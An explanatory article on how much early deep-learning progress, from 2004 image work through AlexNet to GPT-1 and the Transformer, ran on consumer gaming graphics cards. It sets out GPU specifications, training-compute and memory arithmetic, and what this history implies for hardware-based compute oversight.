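# How much frontier AI progress ran on gaming graphics cards, and what that means for compute oversight

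## Gaming cards, datacenter chips and how training compute is counted

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that computes the images on a screen. Nvidia and its competitors designed GPUs mainly for video games, but from the 2000s onward researchers also used them to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Researchers produced several of the results that began modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) on cards that anyone could buy in a shop. The largest AI models now train on many thousands of specialised chips in datacenters. Some governments have begun to write rules around this, because a building full of expensive chips is easier to find than a piece of software. Such rules, known as compute oversight, are based on the hardware or on the amount of arithmetic a developer performs.

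The history of gaming cards bears on whether such rules can work, because if important progress came from hardware that no regulator would think of watching, future progress might too. To judge that argument, readers need to know what the chips do and how engineers count training compute.

Gaming cards, also called consumer GPUs, are graphics cards made for video games and sold in shops, such as Nvidia's GeForce line. Workstation cards are made for professionals such as designers and engineers, and fall between gaming cards and datacenter chips in price and memory. Datacenter chips, such as Nvidia's P100 and H100 and Google's TPUs, are used in servers for AI or scientific computing. The boundaries between these categories are partly commercial. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an analysis of Nvidia's current graphics architecture, the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and the RTX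 5090 gaming card use the same chip design, but the workstation card has 188 working processor blocks and 96 GB of memory, while the gaming card has 170 blocks and 32 GB.

Buyers further blur the line between gaming and datacenter chips by using gaming cards in AI servers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) put the cheapest US listings in September at over $5,000, compared with a launch price of $1,999. By late November, TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) listed the card at $6,500. The RTX 5090 was still the top gaming card in October, according to Bendle's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* (2026). Ahmed's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (2026) cites a leaker who expects a long wait for its successor, though that is only a rumour.

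### Why a graphics chip can train a neural network

To draw one frame of a game, a GPU works out the colours of millions of pixels. It runs a small program, called a shader, on each pixel, and because the runs hardly depend on one another, hundreds of cores can do them at once. GPUs are therefore built mostly for computation. Nvidia's 2008 technical brief for the GeForce GTX 280 gives a rough comparison in which about 80% of a GPU's transistors do computation, against 20% in a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, which uses most of its area to store data.

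A neural network does much the same kind of work. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, and adds up the products. When the network handles a batch of examples together, it multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers. Every entry in the resulting grid is a separate sum, so a separate core can compute it. Training runs these multiplications forward to get an output, then backward to work out how each parameter should change. According to Nvidia, multiplying and summing large grids of numbers makes up the vast majority of neural-network computation. Since its Volta generation, the company has made chips with Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction.

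Researchers still needed a way to program the chips. *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026) dates programmable shaders to around 2001 and CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing GPU programs in the general-purpose language C, to 2006. Before CUDA, scientists had to express their calculations as graphics operations.

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) is an early account of how to run training on a gaming card. Raina and colleagues rewrote the training of one type of network as matrix operations and ran it on a GTX 280, 12 to 72 times faster than on a CPU. The largest networks sped up the most, because large matrices keep all the cores busy.

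They also found that moving data on and off the card was a bottleneck, taking up most of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two 1000-by-1000 matrices. They estimated that arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time, which looks too low. The job needs two billion operations, which would take the card at least 2 milliseconds at its peak speed, or a tenth of the total. To reduce the transfers, they kept all the parameters in the card's own memory throughout training and loaded the examples in large chunks, which works as long as the parameters fit.

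### Speed, memory, bandwidth and links

Speed is one of four properties that largely decide what a card can train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a card's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres driven and kilometres per hour. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

Memory size determines how large a model the card can hold along with the extra numbers that training needs. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the cores, which sit idle when data arrives late. Interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data, matters when a training run uses more than one chip, because the chips have to combine their results at every step.

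| Chip | Class | Year | 32-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fastest link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 | Gaming | 2008 | 0.93 | – | 1 | 142 | PCIe, 12.8 |
| GTX 580 | Gaming | 2010 | 1.58 | – | 1.5 | 192 | PCIe, 16 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 2025 | 104.8 | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | PCIe, 128 |
| P100 | Datacenter | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 16 | 732 | NVLink, 160 |
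| H100 | Datacenter | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | NVLink, 900 |
| Rubin | Datacenter | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 288 | 19,200 | NVLink, 3,000 |

Nearly all of these are Nvidia's own figures. The GTX 580's speed comes from *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), a page on the GPU-computing site hgpu, and equals 512 cores times two operations per clock tick times 1.544 billion ticks a second. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists the same core count and clock speed, and a launch price of $499.

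A chip has a different speed for each number format, and sellers like to advertise the largest. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications when enough of the parameters are zero in the right pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024), speeds are half as high without it, which gives the 989 TFLOP/s used above.

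Nvidia's product page for the GeForce RTX 5090 advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's architecture document shows that this number applies to 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. In the 16-bit format common in training, without sparsity, the card reaches 209.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth as much. A law that sets a limit in operations per second therefore has to specify the number format and whether sparsity counts.

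The RTX 5090 is faster than an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it has about a fifth of the H100's speed and a nineteenth of the speed of Rubin, the datacenter chip that Nvidia now has in full production. The gap in connection speed between chips is wider. The P100 was the first product with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips (AIwire, 2016). Nvidia rated the P100's NVLink at 160 GB/s, five times the 32 GB/s of PCIe, the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection carries about a seventh of what an H100 can exchange over NVLink and less than a twentieth of what Rubin can.

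The arithmetic speed of gaming cards has also grown much faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth. Between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090, the speed available for training rose about 130-fold, while memory capacity grew 21-fold and memory bandwidth ninefold.

Analysts often add up mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. On the 16-bit figures, an RTX 5090 is about 0.21 of an H100-equivalent and a Rubin chip is about 4. The unit measures only speed. Five RTX 5090s come to slightly more than one H100-equivalent, but their memory is split across five cards with slow connections between them.

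### How to count a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. There are two common ways to estimate that total. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For a well-run cluster, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

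The other starts from the model. For a language model,

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts the text. The 6 has a simple origin. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

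Under the model formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one RTX 5090 would need about 16 years, if the model fitted on the card. One H100 would need a little over three years, and a thousand H100s about 30 hours.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, does not fit in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. The rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter in 16-bit form, two for its gradient (the number that indicates which way to change it), four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that Adam keeps. For 7 billion parameters this comes to 112 GB, three and a half times the card's memory, before counting the intermediate results of each layer. By the same rule, a 32 GB card can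 train a model with at most about 2 billion parameters.

Running a finished model takes far less memory than training it, at 2 bytes per parameter, or fewer if the user rounds the parameters to a coarser format. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and 3.5 GB at half a byte, so it runs comfortably on the card that could not train it. Users can train larger models on the same card by, for example, adjusting only a small part of the model, which is less flexible, or keeping some of the numbers in the computer's main memory, which is slower.

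The 112 GB would not fit on an 80 GB H100 either. Developers training in datacenters split the model across chips, which is why they pay for fast links. Four RTX 5090s have enough memory in total, at 128 GB, but they have to exchange data over slower PCIe connections.

The main tools of compute oversight apply to different parts of the hardware formula. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model's developer has legal duties, so it applies to the total on the left-hand side. Cluster reporting is a duty to tell a government about any group of connected chips whose combined speed exceeds a set level, regardless of how the owner uses it. A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips, and sometimes where they are.

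Total training compute depends on how long a cluster runs as well as on its size. A cluster half the size reaches the same total in twice the time, so a patient developer could in principle cross a training-compute threshold on a cluster too small to fall under reporting rules. Large clusters cross such thresholds quickly. Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a site with 27,500 Rubin chips, which have a combined peak of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Lawmakers have begun to set thresholds at around 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the site would perform that much computation in under three days, while a single RTX 5090 would take about 3,800 years.

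### What "frontier progress" can mean

The claim that frontier AI progress ran on gaming cards can refer to three different kinds of achievement. The first is a record result, meaning the best score yet on some test. The usual example is AlexNet, the image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two GTX 580s in 2012. The second is a method, such as a new way of connecting layers, that researchers developed on modest hardware and that developers later used in frontier models, the most capable models of their date. The third is a frontier-scale training run, one whose total FLOP is among the largest of its time.

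Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Two GTX 580s running at peak speed for a week perform 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. A single Rubin chip can do that in about eight minutes, so a training run that set a record in 2012 would be tiny today. A method may also take little compute to discover but a great deal to apply at full scale.

Claims that a result ran on gaming cards need different evidence from claims that it could have. The paper announcing a result will often name the cards it ran on. Working out whether a result could have run on gaming cards takes a calculation, and the two compute formulas and the memory rule are a fair start.

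Whether gaming cards could train a frontier-scale model now is much harder to settle. By arithmetic alone, about 15,300 RTX 5090s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At the November 2026 price, the cards would cost roughly $100 million, excluding servers. But the 40% is an assumption taken from clusters with fast links, and the formula accounts for slow links only through utilisation.

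## Record results on retail cards, 2004 to 2012

The first neural networks on gaming cards set no records. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run, but not train, a network that found text in images. CUDA did not exist yet, so they had to set up the calculation as a drawing task. They stored the network's parameters as one texture (an image that a game would wrap around an object) and the inputs as another, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, a shader multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second and added up the products, so the resulting image was the product of two matrices. The card was about 20 times faster than a CPU, even though almost 90% of its time was spent setting up the textures.

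In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits on a GeForce 6800 Ultra. High-end graphics cards cost $200 to $500 at the time. Training ran up to 3.3 times as fast on the card as their basic program did on a Pentium 4. Intel's optimised maths library made the same Pentium 2.2 times faster, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. ATI's Radeon X800 was faster still, but the network trained on it made about twice as many errors. The Radeon calculated with 24-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which were not precise enough to record the many tiny adjustments made during training.

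Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, moved on to convolutional networks, the type behind most of the later image records. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of parameters, called filters, at every position in an image. Chellapilla and colleagues combined these operations into one large matrix multiplication. That made training 2.4 to 3 times faster on a CPU and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU, so here too most of the gain came from better code.

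### CUDA

Shaders were poorly suited to machine learning. A shader could not pass a number from one pixel to the next, so Steinkraus and colleagues needed several passes to add up a row of numbers. One round of training used about twenty different shaders.

CUDA, available from 2007, made this easier. A programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, and the card runs thousands of copies of it at once, called threads. Each thread's number determines which piece of the data it works on. Threads are grouped into blocks of up to a few hundred. All the threads in a block run on the same part of the chip and share a small, fast memory, so they can add up a row of numbers together. Programs still needed careful design, because the shared memory on the cards of 2009 held only 16 KB, and the card read its main memory efficiently only when neighbouring threads used neighbouring data.

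CUDA was slow to catch on. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But CUDA greatly helped neural-network researchers because it ran on ordinary GeForce cards.

Raina and colleagues ran their 2009 experiments on the GTX 280 graphics card. Their largest fully connected network had 45 million parameters, while the published networks of the same family that they looked up had under 4 million. The card trained it on a million image patches in about 29 minutes, 72 times faster than a dual-core processor, which needed almost 35 hours. They also estimated that a four-layer network with around 100 million parameters would take about a day to train on the card and several weeks on a processor.

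The 72-fold speedup is for the largest network. For the smallest, with 0.6 million parameters, the card was only 13 times faster than the processor. Between the smallest network and the largest, the card's time per parameter fell by about 40%, while the processor's more than tripled. Most of the difference between 13 and 72 therefore comes from the processor taking longer per parameter on large networks.

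In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported even larger speed-ups for convolutional networks, 95 to 115 times on a GTX 285. They compared the card with a program that used only one core of a processor, which exaggerates the card's advantage. Memory was already a constraint. Even after they merged two kinds of layer into one to save space, the card's 1 GB could hold only a few dozen large images at a time. Their network misclassified 8.6% of the images in NORB, a test set of photographed toys, which was worse than a 5.9% result from 2004. Raina and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, so neither paper counts as a record result.

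### Handwritten digits and small photographs

IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, then set a run of records. The first was on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain multi-layer networks on a GTX 280. They used back-propagation, the standard training procedure since the 1980s, but with larger networks and more training images, which the program created by rotating, stretching and warping the originals before every pass. The best network had 12 million parameters, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 0.35% of the test digits.

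The previous best error rate was 0.39%, a difference of four misread digits in 10,000, which could easily be luck. The comparison with a 2003 network of the same plain type is more telling, because its error rate was 0.70%. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

Their own later experiments complicate this, because warping the training images cut the error by more than half on the same hardware. In Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, small networks had error rates of 1.7% to 1.9% when trained on the original images and 0.6% to 0.75% when trained on warped ones. The extra images would have been of little use, though, without a machine fast enough to train on them. The group also averaged the answers of seven large networks trained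 on a GTX 480, which brought the record down to 0.31%.

The 2010 run used only about 3% of the GTX 280's peak speed. The program adjusted up to 5 billion parameters a second, which is 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 6 FLOP per adjustment. Utilization was probably this low because the program updated the network after every image, so the card had to read millions of parameters from memory to process one small picture. The whole run took roughly 10^16 FLOP.

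IDSIA then turned to convolutional networks. For *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), the group used a computer with two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s. Its networks set records on NORB and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The paper also claims a record on MNIST, but its error rate of 0.35% only equalled that of the 2010 network and was worse than the committee's 0.31%. Uetz and Behnke had set the earlier NORB record of 2.87% in 2009, also with a network running on a GPU, though Cireşan and colleagues do not name the card.

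On NORB, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a processor. Five passes were enough, so training a network on the card took about three hours. The group could therefore train its best design 100 times from different random starting points, which would have taken about two years on a single processor. The error rates ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so a team with time for only one run could have got a result anywhere in that range.

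*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported even better results, including a 0.23% error rate on MNIST and half the human error rate on traffic signs. The group trained the 25 traffic-sign networks in 37 hours on four GPUs. The paper does not name the GPU model, but the GPUs were probably gaming cards, since the group had used gaming cards a year earlier.

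### AlexNet

All these tests used small sets of small pictures. ImageNet was far larger. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, and her students released it in 2009 with about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

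In 2011, Ilya Sutskever persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow graduate student at the University of Toronto, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code to train such networks on CIFAR-10. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky trained the ImageNet network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it.

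The final network had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. Two GTX 580s trained it in five to six days, making 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest's images, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier result. In the 2012 contest, the team's entry had an error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

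| Work | Cards | Test | Training time | Error | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | MNIST | 114.5 hours | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, March 2011 | GTX 480 | MNIST, seven networks | Not stated | 0.31% | 0.35% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Two GTX 480, two GTX 580 | NORB | About 3 hours per network | 2.53% | 2.87% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Two GTX 480, two GTX 580 | CIFAR-10 | 9 minutes per pass | 19.51% | 20.40% |
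| Krizhevsky and colleagues | Two GTX 580 | ImageNet, 2010 contest | 5 to 6 days | 17.0% (top-5) | 25.7% |

The improvement on ImageNet was much larger than the others. A record on MNIST meant classifying a few more digits correctly, but for about one ImageNet picture in eleven, the new network was right where the best earlier method had been wrong.

#### Why it took two cards

The standard GTX 580 had 1.5 GB of memory. Krizhevsky used a 3 GB version, but the network was still too big for one card. Its 60 million parameters would have fit, even with their gradients and the running averages that smooth the adjustments. Each of these three values takes 4 bytes in 32-bit arithmetic, for a total of 720 MB.

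The rest of the memory held intermediate results. A card has to keep the output of every neuron, for every image in the batch, until the backward pass uses it. AlexNet had 650,000 neurons and trained on batches of 128 images, so the outputs took about 330 MB and their gradients took the same again, bringing the total so far to about 1.4 GB. The card also had to store the results of the steps between layers, which rescale the outputs and shrink the images, and needed working space for the convolutions. Smaller batches would have saved some memory but used the card's cores less efficiently.

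Krizhevsky put half of each layer on each card. GTX 580s in the same computer could read each other's memory over PCIe without going through the computer's main memory. To limit this traffic, he let the cards exchange data only for certain layers. Every neuron in the third layer and the three fully connected layers received inputs from both cards, while neurons in the second, fourth and fifth layers received inputs only from their own card.

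Based on the layer sizes, the cards exchanged about 22 MB per batch at the third layer on the forward pass. That transfer takes a few milliseconds over PCIe, while processing the whole batch took more than half a second. The slow link did little harm because there were only two cards and the network's design kept most of the data on the card that produced it.

Accounts of the record also usually overstate the importance of the second card. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version on one card, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher. That error rate would still have beaten the earlier record by about seven points.

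#### How much compute it took

The formula for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, underestimates AlexNet's training compute by a factor of more than ten if images replace tokens. It gives 6 × (60 million) × (108 million images seen over 90 passes), or about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. The estimate is too low because a convolutional network uses each filter at many positions in every image. AlexNet's first layer has only about 35,000 parameters, but it applies them at 3,025 positions, which takes 105 million multiplications per image. The last three layers hold nearly all of the parameters but do about 8% of the arithmetic.

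Adding up the multiplications and additions in every layer gives about 1.45 × 10^9 FLOP for one forward pass. With the backward pass, the total for each image is three times that:

FLOP ≈ 3 × (1.45 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17

As a check, the hardware formula gives 1.4 to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP for two GTX 580s running for five to six days at their peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s each. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 30%, which is plausible for carefully written code. AlexNet therefore took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, some 40 times as much as the 2010 digit network. An RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation would perform that much arithmetic in about an hour and a half. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 20 million times AlexNet's total.

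This figure covers one run of one network. The winning contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. The preceding year of adjustments used additional compute, though two cards running nonstop could have completed at most about 65 runs as long as the one counted here. The whole project probably used less than 10^20 FLOP, on hardware that a student could keep at home.

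### Deep learning on other hardware

Gaming cards were central to the image records, but other important results of the period came from different machines. Hinton's students at Toronto had their first GPU successes in speech recognition, before AlexNet. In 2009 the group used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech better than Hinton had expected. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, he recalled that he then asked Nvidia for a free one and the company refused.

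The group's published speech work, however, used a Tesla S1070, a server unit that Nvidia sold for scientific computing. Its four processors used almost the same chip as the GTX 280, and the main difference was that each had 4 GB of memory instead of 1 GB. Gaming cards could probably have produced this result, but it should not be counted as a result on gaming cards.

Word2vec was trained on ordinary processors, not graphics cards. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published it in January 2013. It turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day. The model was so simple that each training step only looked up a few lists in memory and changed them slightly, which left less arithmetic for a graphics card's hundreds of cores to speed up. Google also had enough processors to run much bigger jobs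 without graphics cards. In 2012 it trained an image network on 16,000 processor cores.

Gaming cards mattered most to people without a datacenter whose networks needed a lot of arithmetic but fit in a few gigabytes of memory. That is a narrower role than "deep learning began on gaming cards" suggests.

### Cards, data and method

The years around AlexNet are close to a natural experiment on the roles of large datasets, gaming cards and deep convolutional networks. Teams in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had the data and could buy suitable gaming cards. The winners used support vector machines, an older method that learns boundaries between classes, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. IDSIA was already using gaming cards and deep convolutional networks in 2011. As Hsu notes, its networks won four image contests that year, but on smaller datasets, and most computer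 vision researchers carried on as before. The large jump came with AlexNet, which combined all three.

ImageNet depended on paid human labour rather than cheap hardware. Li's group first planned to have students check the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. The group instead paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and finished in about two years, with three people looking at each picture. A network with 60 million parameters needs many examples, because otherwise it memorises its training images and does badly on new ones.

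AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type Yann LeCun had developed decades earlier for reading handwriting. A well-known one from 1998 had seven layers to AlexNet's eight, but only 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many. Besides making the network larger, Krizhevsky and colleagues used neurons that output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. In a small test on CIFAR-10, a network with these neurons reached the same training error in a sixth as many passes through the data as one with the usual kind. At least for that network, this saved as much training time as a card six times as fast would have. The team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout roughly doubled the training needed, so they were using extra compute to get more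 out of the data.

The cards' contribution was to save time. IDSIA's largest networks ran about 60 times faster on a gaming card than on a processor. At that rate, AlexNet's final training run would have taken almost two years on a single processor. Better code that used all of the processor's cores might have made the run several times faster, and a company with thousands of processors could have finished it in days. A student with one computer could not have matched that speed, let alone completed a year's worth of trial and error. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate had limited the size of their network, and that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

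## How the largest training runs left gaming cards, 2013 to 2020

After AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, the next step was to connect dozens of them. The network to beat, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), had 1 billion connections and used no graphics cards. It was trained at Google for three days on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. Although its 10 million training images had no labels, some of its neurons learned to respond to human faces and others to cats. After further training on labelled photographs, it set a record on the full ImageNet collection, choosing the right category out of 20,000 for 15.8% of images.

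A year later, a team from Stanford and Nvidia reached the same scale with 12 gaming cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes servers that each held four GTX 680 cards, each with 4 GB of memory. Three servers trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting neuron was right 88% of the time on a test where guessing scores 65%. With all 16 servers and 64 cards, the team trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. It was more than six times the size of the largest earlier network.

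### The network between the cards

The cards were ordinary retail products, connected by more specialized equipment. The simplest way to train on many cards is data parallelism. Each card holds a full copy of the network and works on different examples, and the cards average their gradients after every step. Coates and colleagues considered this for a network of 250 million parameters, which take up 1 GB. A card could compute the gradient in milliseconds per image, but copying 1 GB to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds, so the cards would have been idle nearly all the time.

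The team therefore used InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, with a top speed of 56 gigabits per second. Sending 1 GB still takes about 0.14 seconds at that speed, so they also divided the work differently. Each card handled one region of the images and the neurons that processed it, an arrangement called model parallelism. The cards exchanged only the values needed for neighbouring regions, but they had to do so at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. InfiniBand suits these frequent exchanges because it delivers small messages in microseconds. A training step on 96 images took less than 0.6 seconds for the most demanding part of the largest network.

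The team's first program ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the network's neurons into blocks, so that all the neurons in a block took input from the same part of the image. This let the card process each block as an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main steps ran at 700 to 885 billion operations per second.

In 2013 the largest known neural network ran on gaming cards, but the networking equipment and the code mattered more than the choice of card in making 64 of them work as one machine. The extra size did not improve the results. The best face neuron in the 11-billion-parameter network was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in the smaller one, and the best cat neuron was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0%. Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

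### The overlap years

For the next five years, researchers produced leading results on gaming cards, workstation cards and datacenter chips. Several used Titans, expensive Nvidia cards that are hard to classify.

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained image networks with up to 19 layers at Oxford. Training each network took two to three weeks on a computer with four Titan Black cards. Their team, VGG, came first at locating objects and second at classifying them in that year's ImageNet contest. Training the 16-layer version took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 20 times AlexNet's total, estimating both by counting the multiplications in every layer.

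Simonyan and Zisserman used data parallelism to make four cards run 3.75 times as fast as one. Their 16-layer network gained much less in *MatConvNet* (2014), a paper on a software package. Communication overhead between the cards limited the gain, and four Titan Blacks raised the network's speed from 20 images a second to 45. Both experiments used the same model of card, so the difference probably came from the software.

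Three researchers who wrote the 2013 Stanford paper later worked on a speech recogniser at the Chinese company Baidu. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes servers with eight Titan X cards each, connected by InfiniBand. A training run used 8 or 16 cards and took three to five days. Sixteen cards sustained about 50 TFLOP/s, or half their peak, so a 16-card run used 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. On several tests the system transcribed speech at least as accurately as paid human workers.

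OpenAI, then less than a year old, also had its own servers, mainly with Titan Xs. OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016) describes an experiment that outgrew them within a few weeks, going from a single Titan X to 60 and then to nearly 1,600 GPUs rented from Amazon. By January 2018, the lab ran its largest jobs directly on cloud machines, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018).

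#### Language models

Language research stayed on small hardware for longer. ELMo, an early 2018 system from the Allen Institute for AI, represents each word according to the sentence around it, which improved results on several language tasks. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reports in its text that ELMo was trained on three GTX 1080s for two weeks. Its cost table lists three P100s instead, probably because the cost estimate used cloud prices for that chip. The code notes in AllenNLP's *bilm-tf* confirm the number of GPUs but not which kind they were.

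The first GPT model followed in June 2018. OpenAI trained it for a month on one machine with eight GPUs, which it called "commodity hardware". OpenAI's compute calculation lists "8 P600 GPU's" at 12 TFLOP/s each. The P600 was a small workstation card about a tenth as fast, so this is almost certainly a typo for the P6000, a top workstation card that did reach 12 TFLOP/s. Training used 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The model beat the previous best score on 12 of the 15 results OpenAI listed, with large gains in commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

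GPT-1 probably could have been trained on gaming cards. Its 117 million parameters need under 2 GB by the 16-byte rule, and the GTX 1080 Ti gaming card was almost as fast as a P6000. The 1080 Ti had 11 GB of memory compared with the P6000's 24 GB, so it would have had to process fewer examples at a time.

#### The Transformer

GPT-1 used the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the design, trained its models on one machine with eight P100 datacenter chips. The smaller translation model took 12 hours to train, and the larger one, with 213 million parameters, took three and a half days. The larger run used at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, the total if the chips had run at full 32-bit speed throughout.

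The Transformer, the most important design in modern AI, was developed on datacenter chips but did not depend on them. A GTX 1080 Ti gaming card had slightly more 32-bit speed than a P100, and its slower PCIe connection would have slowed training only a little. The larger Transformer model's gradients take up about 0.85 GB, and averaging them across eight cards takes roughly 0.1 seconds over PCIe, compared with one second for each training step on the P100s.

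*Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of English-to-Czech translation, recommends the larger Transformer to anyone who has at least a day for training and a GPU with 11 GB of memory, the amount in a GTX 1080 Ti. Its best model trained on eight GPUs for eight days and beat the winner of a 2017 translation contest on several automatic measures.

#### Runs that needed a datacenter

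By then a few companies were training at a larger scale. Google's DeepMind reported training one network for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, on 50 GPUs for about three weeks. That is roughly 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than 2,000 for a Deep Speech 2 run. DeepMind did not name the GPU model, so we can't be sure whether AlphaGo trained on gaming cards, although Google later disclosed that the program ran on TPUs during the match. For AlphaZero, its successor from late 2017, Google used 5,000 TPUs to play practice games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. Volunteers later trained similar game engines on home computers.

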